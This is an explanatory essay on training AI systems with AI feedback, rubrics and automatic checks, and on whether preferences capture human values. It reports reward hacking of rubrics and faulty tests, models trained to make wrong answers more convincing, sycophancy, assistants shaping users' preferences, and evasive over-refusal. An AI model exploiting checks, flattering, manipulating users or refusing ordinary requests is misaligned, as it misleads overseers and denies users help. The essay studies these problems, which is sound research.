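AI feedback replaces human raters' judgements with those of a model, which is often guided by written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used it in *Constitutional AI* to train an Anthropic assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm.

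The team began with a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it complied with many harmful requests. When a user asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The team then told the model to criticise its answer, and it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. Told to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking the wifi.

The team repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. It then trained a base model to imitate the revised answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the critiques made almost no difference.

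The next stage replaced human comparisons of answers to harmful prompts with a model's judgements. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model received both, with a principle such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Its probabilities for the two answers became the label. If it gave answer A a probability of 70%, the reward model learned to score A 0.85 higher than B. Human raters still judged helpfulness. The team combined their 135,296 comparisons with the feedback model's labels, trained a reward model on the mixture and then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

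In another version, the feedback model reasoned before choosing, which pushed its probabilities for every choice close to 0% or 100%. Training on those labels produced extreme answers, so the team limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This weakened the optimisation by shrinking the reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41 and a 99% label to a gap of 4.6. At β = 5, the first gap multiplies the better answer's relative weight by 7.6 and the second by more than nine billion.

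### Refusals under human and AI labels

Crowdworkers judged the models trained with AI feedback to be less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The models trained on human labels often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that", while those trained with AI feedback were almost never evasive and explained their objections.

The AI and the human raters had different instructions, so this result doesn't show that AI feedback is better than human feedback. Anthropic had asked the raters who supplied the original labels only which answer was less harmful, which probably favoured evasion. For the new evaluation, it told crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion if both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the change. Training on labels from human raters who had the new instructions might have produced a similar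 model.

The experiment shows that written principles are easier to correct than human feedback. When the models became too accusatory, the team rewrote some principles and the answers seemed to improve. With human feedback, the team would have had to collect new comparisons.

AI feedback did not prevent overoptimisation. Models trained for too long became harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. One model gave this kind of reassurance to a user who had asked whether white people were superior to other races.

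### Published principles

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles for Claude with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind them. The blogger Simon Willison's post *Claude's new constitution* (2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. Claude uses the document to generate training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic expects explanations to work better than rules in unfamiliar situations, though it keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters. In its announcement, Anthropic argues for this approach but gives no measurements, and it warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to the document.

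OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it writes mainly for people and uses as a target for training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why models still depart from it. Training may lag behind a new version, teach the wrong behaviour by accident or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

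Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. They used models to help write 596 test conversations, each with a short rubric defining an acceptable answer, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the results. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Because GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, some of its lead may come from favouring its own answers. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are not weighted by importance or frequency.

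### Rubrics as rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models on open-ended questions. A rubric lists criteria and the number of points each is worth. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the points earned divided by the total available. Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for listing the signs of an emergency, 3 for the correct dose of paracetamol and 2 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that gets the first two right but recommends aspirin receives a reward of 0.8.

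Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model learns to exploit such rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong AI judge. A panel of three frontier models then checked the judge's decisions. The table gives the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected:

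| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, an increasing share of the model's apparent progress was false. The judge's most common error was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer satisfied only one part. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward did not show this decline.

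The strong judge largely solved that problem, but the panel's preference depended on whether it used the rubric. On medical questions, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while conciseness had fallen by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

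Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' contents explain the decline. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. They did not test this explanation by changing the weights.

The answers became longer and less accurate during this training, even though no human rater judged them. The judges that rated these answers worse were also AI models, so they could make the same mistakes as the training judge. But AI judges usually favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is fairly convincing.

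### Biases of AI judges

Most AI judges favour length more than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 17.3% in AI judges and 12.9% in people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found that the bias was 11.3 points larger than in people for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 points larger for Llama 3.3 70B, but about 2 points smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini. Excluding three judges with low validity raised the average difference from 4.7 to 6.5 points, so a judge with a small length bias isn't necessarily a good one.

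People sometimes strongly favour longer answers too. In *PRIMEAPE*, human raters judged the longer Hindi answer more relevant 85.6% of the time. But people seem to judge wordiness by more than word count. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI ratings of wordiness correlated with length at 0.87 and human ratings at 0.44, so length accounts for about 76% of the variation in the AI ratings and 19% in the human ones.

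The order of the answers also affects AI judges more than it affects people. In *MTalk-Bench*, people showed minimal position bias, while Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the answer in the top position by 4.7%. When the AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* compared the overall quality of answers in both orders, they chose whichever answer came first both times in about 16% of cases and whichever came second both times in about 5%.

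Position bias is the least harmful of these faults in training. If developers shuffle the answers, the bias adds noise to the comparisons but doesn't favour any kind of answer. They can also have the judge compare each pair in both orders, which is cheaper with a model than with a person. Length bias is more harmful because a policy can learn to write longer answers.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It has no direct counterpart in human raters, because they don't judge their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it particularly concerning because it can directly undermine evaluations. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found self-preference in judges that handle both images and text. It also found a bias towards length in these judges, which was stronger than their bias towards position. In training, self-preference would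 reward a policy for resembling its judge.

The evidence on confident tone is less direct. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists two related biases: a preference for specific details, such as numbers and technical terms, and a sensitivity to emotional tone. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges. Leng's reward models also scored answers higher when they stated high confidence. It remains unclear whether assertive wording sways AI judges more easily than it sways people.

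Using several AI judges does not remove a bias they share. In the study of wordiness, AI ratings of models' behaviour agreed with the models' self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. A developer who relied on agreement among AI judges would have taken this as confirmation that the self-descriptions were accurate.

### Convincing errors without human raters

Wen's experiment suggested that training on a flawed reward can teach a model to mislead people. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar effect with no people involved. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them without seeing the solution. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, slightly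 fewer than before.

The errors also became more convincing to other models. These are the shares of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The original 4B model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three families of judge at once, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Eisenstein found the same weakness in reward-model ensembles.

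To make the model inaccurate, the experiment stopped it from reasoning before it answered. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it is largest on problems the model can rarely solve. When the model could reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. In a repeat with a Gemma model, acceptance became inflated in three of five runs.

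Judges did much better when they had to write down their own answer before assessing the model's. They accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told them to recompute the solution. A judge that writes its own answer first accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, so the method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. A small model judging computer programs did worse with this method, and its own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also does not yet extend to questions without a single correct answer.

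### Automatic checks

Automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against tests, are not affected by how persuasive the answer is. In a control experiment, Zhou replaced the AI judge's verdict with an exact check of the final answer. The gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by about three points. This is good evidence that the judge's errors, rather than DPO itself, had made the wrong answers more convincing.

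A check on the final answer doesn't reward a model for faithfully explaining how it reached that answer. If 30% of a model's correct solutions come with unfaithful explanations, the check gives them the same reward as the rest. Under the reweighting formula, they therefore remain 30% of correct solutions, however strong the optimisation. Kalai's team showed that right-or-wrong checks also reward guessing.

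A model can also pass a faulty check without doing the task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes checkers that run only the tests the model can see, or that accept printed text as proof that a program works. The danger is greatest on hard tasks. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, 1% pass only because they exploit flaws in the tests, and the rest fail. If every passing program has a reward of 1, training at β = 5 produces 86% correct programs and 9% that exploit the tests. If only 0.1% are correct at the start and 1% still exploit the tests, training produces 6% correct programs and 57% that exploit the tests.

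It is hard to say how common such tricks are. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites earlier work in which exploiting loopholes alone solved some major benchmarks almost perfectly, but adds that ways to measure this behaviour are still limited. Its method plants known loopholes in test environments, allowing automatic checks on whether a model exploits them.

Developers can repair a faulty check by adding tests, but AI-written tests need checking too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the new tests written by language models rejected the correct program. An AI judge then assessed whether new tests would block known tricks. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of its "yes" verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. The judge also classified seven exploitable tasks as fixed, when only one was.

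No program can check whether advice to a grieving friend is kind or whether a poem is good. For such requests, developers have to use people, AI judges or rubrics instead.

### Effects of changing the judge

Few experiments compare different kinds of feedback on the same model. Bai and colleagues compared the effects of human and AI labels on harmful and evasive answers, and Zhou compared the effects of an AI judge and an exact check on accuracy. Neither study measured sycophancy or used all three kinds of feedback (human, AI and exact checks).

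The results suggest that human raters are one source of error among several. Written principles made evasive refusals rarer, though better instructions to raters might have had the same effect. A reliable automatic check prevents convincing but wrong answers from being rewarded, but an AI judge can reward them just as people can. Most AI judges would probably make long-windedness worse, since they favour length more than people do.

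Other errors now come from whoever writes the principles, rubrics or tests instead of from the raters. A rater might have noticed that a medical answer was bloated, but the judges in Mahmoud's experiment rewarded it for covering the listed points. Overoptimisation occurs with every kind of imperfect judge. Disagreement also remains, because a single set of principles applies one standard to everyone, whoever chooses it.

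It is uncertain whether these replacements reduce sycophancy. An AI judge has no stake in the user's dispute and can apply a principle against flattery, such as the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, but its own training may have taught it to favour agreement. Automatic checks can penalise agreement with a wrong answer in mathematics, but they can't do this in matters of opinion. OLMo 3 became more likely to echo users' opinions during its training with verifiable rewards. To separate these effects, researchers could train one copy of a model on human judgements, a second on AI judgements made under the same instructions, and a third on automatic checks of the same questions.

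## Whether feedback can capture human values

A person, an AI judge and an automatic check all need a standard for what counts as a good answer. Preference training takes that standard from people's choices. Critics argue that even a perfect record of those choices would be the wrong target, because what people choose can differ from what they value.

### Four senses of what a person wants

Suppose an exhausted nurse asks a chatbot how many caffeine tablets she needs to get through an extra night shift. There are at least four standards for a good answer, and each favours a different one:

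| Standard | Best answer |
|---|---|
| What she would choose now | A number of tablets |
| What she would choose with full information and time to think | A plan for naps and coffee, because tablets would ruin her sleep the next day and she still wants the overtime pay |
| What is good for her | Advice to call in sick just before the shift, so that she can rest without admitting she took on too much |
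| What she owes to others | Advice to tell her manager now, so that the ward can find someone fit to work |

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment, and finds problems with all four. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, and some want to harm others. People with few opportunities may ask for little because they have learned to expect little. Better information corrects factual mistakes, but a fully informed person can still want something cruel or self-destructive.

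Interests are a safer guide, since people broadly agree that health, security and education are good for them. But stealing can also be in someone's interest, so Gabriel favours values, meaning what the model morally ought to do according to a person or society. In practice, developers can use only people's beliefs about values, and those beliefs differ.

A thumbs-up from the nurse records only the first standard. To treat it as a guide to the others, developers must assume that choices reveal preferences, that preferences are stable, that they express what people value, and that developers can add them up across people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges all four assumptions.

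### Telling goals from errors

People make mistakes, so anyone who infers a goal from a choice must also judge whether the choice was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. She calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have that pair, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has it. These goals are opposites, but either would explain her call.

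Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem remains even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe a person by a goal and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the goal into behaviour, biases included. Any goal can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Take a rater who always chooses the more flattering of two answers:

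| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Always chooses what she wants |
| Frankness | Always chooses the opposite of what she wants |
| None | Always chooses the flattering answer, whatever her goal |
| Frankness | Tries to choose the franker answer, but flattery makes an answer seem more honest to her |

All four explanations predict the same choices. When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the rater's behaviour. The first three contain little else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. We can't even use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few characters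 to the program.

The last explanation is the most realistic, but it has to specify how much flattery sways her and on which subjects. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are therefore longer than the others, though they do not prove this. Their proof about the short explanations assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

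People's values can be inferred from their choices with the help of normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about one another's goals and errors, so they must share some of these assumptions. The Bradley–Terry formula includes the normative assumption that raters usually choose what they value more and err only at random. If a rater chose the flattering answer nine times in ten, the formula would give it a reward 2.2 points higher than the alternative, whether she enjoyed the flattery or was fooled by it.

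Tan and colleagues prefer an assumption called resource rationality, which treats many errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. Suppose a rater chooses a flattering answer after thinking for ten seconds but a frank one after ten minutes. Under this assumption, she probably wants frankness. Without it, one could equally conclude that long thought confuses her. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can apply resource rationality in practice, partly because it explains biases as suited to the conditions in which people evolved, and what people want differs from what evolution selected for.

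Their theorem shows that preference training depends on an assumption that no amount of behavioural data can confirm, not that the training must fail. The usual assumption is that people's errors are random, but the evidence on sycophancy and assertive errors suggests that this is often false.

### Choice blindness

Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected, an effect called choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in the kind of task that produces preference data. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset. After some of the choices, they saw only the chosen answer on a new page and were asked why they chose it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under the words "You selected this response as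 the better one."

Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page instead showed the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The reasons people gave are more informative than the detection rate:

| Reason given after a swap | Share |
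|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to match either answer | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of cases, people invented a reason for a choice they had not made. More often, the reason matched their original choice, so some of that preference remained. Language models sorted the reasons into these groups, with some manual checking.

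The experiment suggests that many ratings reflect a weak preference that people can't later identify or explain, at least among online workers judging text that doesn't matter to them. However, the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not an error rate for preference data, because the swaps came after the choices, and each original choice may have been sound. Some participants may also have noticed a swap but said nothing. A more direct test would ask the same people to compare the same pairs again some weeks later, which Wu leaves for future work.

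Developers could easily overlook unstable ratings. Wu found that randomly reversing about 16% of the training labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers in the smaller of two reward models. Yet reversing 20% lowered that model's accuracy on test pairs by only 2.5 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs hardest to separate did far more damage than reversing the easiest 30%. People's choices are also likely to be least stable on these close pairs.

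### Models that change the people who judge them

Preferences also change over longer periods, and a model can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to please when she is content than when she is trying to diet. Alice would end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

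A second example shows why training can favour such influence. Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one −100. But watching it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him ten conspiracy theories scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him.

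Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing judgements should count. Each has a serious weakness:

| Judgement that counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Their judgement at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to being influenced |
| Their judgement at the start | Holds people to preferences they may have outgrown |
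| The judgements they would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people to improve on these |
| Their judgement at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| Their immediate reaction only | Rewards clickbait that people later regret |
| One judgement that developers consider correct | Requires developers to choose it |
| Every judgement they could come to hold, all of which must prefer the system's actions to inaction | May permit only inaction |

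Ordinary preference training resembles two of these, since it relies on a rater's judgement after reading an answer and usually looks only one answer ahead. Carroll and colleagues point out that nothing in this arrangement stops a model from winning the rater over by flattery, an air of authority or hidden information. However, misleading people about an answer is different from changing what they want. A model has little opportunity to change what a paid rater wants if the rater reads only a few isolated answers, but an assistant that talks to the same user for months has far more, especially if developers train it on that user's ratings.

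The argument relies on small invented examples, not measurements of real users. It also doesn't provide a way to tell which influence is bad. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a pupil who hates his first piano lesson and comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that changing the story behind the numbers can reverse one's verdict. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgement should count.

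### Preferences without reasons

Even a stable preference doesn't show why someone holds it. Two raters may prefer the same short answer, one because the question was simple and the other because she dislikes reading. If the question were about a tenancy agreement, the first would want a longer answer and the second would still want a short one. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values such as honesty, health and beauty, and that a model needs some grasp of those values to predict what people would endorse in new situations.

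A single reward scale also assumes that people can always weigh one value against another. Tan's team gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to say which is better. If they found the two equally good, a slightly higher income at home would make staying the better option, but they might still be unable to choose.

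The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent such a gap. Call the two options Stay and Go, and let Stay+ be Stay with a slightly higher income. Suppose people choose Stay+ over Stay 90% of the time, but choose at random between either one and Go. The best-fitting rewards are 0.58 for Stay+, 0 for Go and −0.58 for Stay. With these rewards, the reward model predicts that people will choose Stay+ over Go 64% of the time, though they actually do so half the time. If a language model starts by recommending Stay+ and Go equally often, training at β = 5 makes it recommend Stay+ 95% of the time, whereas a good adviser would explain what was at stake and leave the choice to the person.

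Tan and colleagues accept that reward models can suit narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or ask for help with homework, they can usually weigh cost against quality, or correctness against length. The problem is more serious for a general assistant that advises on many parts of someone's life.

### Adding preferences together

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's preferences. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so that a number can represent how much each of them values an outcome. If the system must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, its utility has to be a weighted sum:

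U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it requires everyone to have the same beliefs about the facts. Its axioms also require people to be able to rank every pair of options, and the choice between Stay and Go already violates that requirement. Comparisons between people are harder still, and the choices in a preference dataset don't show how much each person has at stake.

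Tan and colleagues add that developers may be combining answers to the wrong question. If asked, most users may say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but this doesn't show whether the model should copy them. Majorities can also misjudge harm. Suppose one rater in ten recognises an antisemitic trope and always rejects the answer that contains it, while the others see no difference and choose at random. The answer with the trope still wins 45% of its comparisons, and its reward is only 0.2 lower than the reward for an answer without it.

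### Prohibitions instead of preferences

If ideals are hard to convey, developers might do better to teach a model what to avoid. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that which answer is better depends on the user, the purpose and many interacting qualities, while errors are supposedly simpler. For example, calling Paris the capital of Germany is a mistake no matter who asked the question, and anyone can check it. Each added prohibition can only shrink the set of allowed answers, so enough of them should leave only acceptable ones.

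The argument has some experimental support. Cheng cites work on mathematical reasoning in which penalising wrong solutions, without rewarding right ones, matched full reinforcement learning. The model already gave some correct solutions, and penalising the wrong ones made the correct ones more likely. But mathematics has automatic checks that reliably identify wrong solutions.

Refusal training shows what happens without such a check. A model needs context to know whether a rule applies, even one that seems as simple as "Do not help with illegal drugs." Llama 2, for example, took a question about a can of coke to be about drugs. Requests with both legitimate and harmful uses are even harder to judge.

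A refusal also breaks none of these prohibitions. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a set of requests are helpful and safe, 30% are harmful and 10% are refusals. If training subtracts one point from every harmful answer and β is 5, harmful answers almost disappear and refusals rise to 14%. If training also mistakenly penalizes 90% of the safe answers, refusals rise to 60%. A rule against needless refusals would help only if the model could already tell which requests were harmless.

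Some of Cheng's other evidence is weak. The paper credits Constitutional AI with making Claude less sycophantic and cites Sharma's study, but that study found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, including Claude. Anthropic's principles were not purely negative either, since one called for what a wise and friendly person would say. The paper also lists KTO among the successes of negative feedback, although KTO learns from both good and bad examples.

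Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and would use prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logic. This narrower proposal is more plausible. It works best for a short list of clear violations and for errors that a person or program can detect. Raters who miss a convincing falsehood when comparing answers will probably also miss it when asked what is wrong.

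### Feedback as evidence about values

Many of these objections are weaker if feedback is only evidence about values and does not define them. A doctor uses a patient's account of pain without treating it as a complete diagnosis. Tan and colleagues defend much of current practice by treating feedback as evidence. InstructGPT's raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than saying what they personally wanted. Their ratings helped the model learn a standard suited to an assistant, though the developers described the result as alignment with preferences.

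This reply works only if developers know roughly how ratings go wrong and the errors do not change much during training. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve of 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. An approved answer then has a 60% chance of being correct, up from 50% before rating. If training makes wrong answers so convincing that raters approve of 90% of those too, approval is no longer evidence that an answer is correct.

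Another reply is that language models don't have to learn values from ratings alone. They have already been trained on text in which people praise, blame, regret and explain, and Tan's team thinks they may have learned roughly how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest". This could supply some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann require. For example, a model trained on many accounts of people who regretted trusting a flatterer has some evidence that a rater who chooses flattery is making a mistake.

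This reply works only if the norms in the text are good and training leads the model to act on them. Models' covert prejudice against speakers of African American English probably came from text too. More generally, Gabriel points out that no record of what people do or believe can establish what they ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Even a model with an accurate idea of honesty may learn to flatter if flattery earns more reward.

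Developers can also try to improve the choices themselves by giving raters more time, having them state their criteria before they choose, or estimating what they would prefer if they were better informed. They can go further and write principles that override conflicting choices. In the nurse's case, a principle about risks to third parties could favour an answer that advises telling her manager, even if she would give it a thumbs-down.

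Deliberation helps only if further thought brings people closer to their values, rather than leaving them with the last persuasive argument they heard. In Carro's debate experiment, discussion among participants did not make them more accurate. Principles need an interpreter that applies them as intended and an author with some right to write them.

### Who may choose the principles

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that most technical discussion of alignment is about one person and one AI system. But a principle for a model with millions of users applies to people with very different moral beliefs. Gabriel therefore argues that the task is to find principles people can accept as fair despite their disagreements, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines.

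Tan and colleagues likewise want those affected to negotiate the standards, but they expect different standards for different systems. A tutor and a legal assistant have different duties, so society doesn't need to agree on one set of values for every model. The way people negotiate the standards could vary too. For example, copyright holders might have a veto over copying. The people most exposed to a kind of harm might have more say about what counts as harmful, partly because they often know more about it.

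This approach assumes that enough agreement is possible and that developers will accept the result. For now, developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI write the main documents themselves. Because the documents are published, outsiders can criticise a principle, but they can't vote on it.

Negotiation also favours people who can take part. Gabriel asks whether the interests of future generations and animals should count, and neither group can rate an answer or attend a meeting. The nurse's patients are in a similar position, because they have the most to lose if she works while exhausted but will never see the chatbot's advice.
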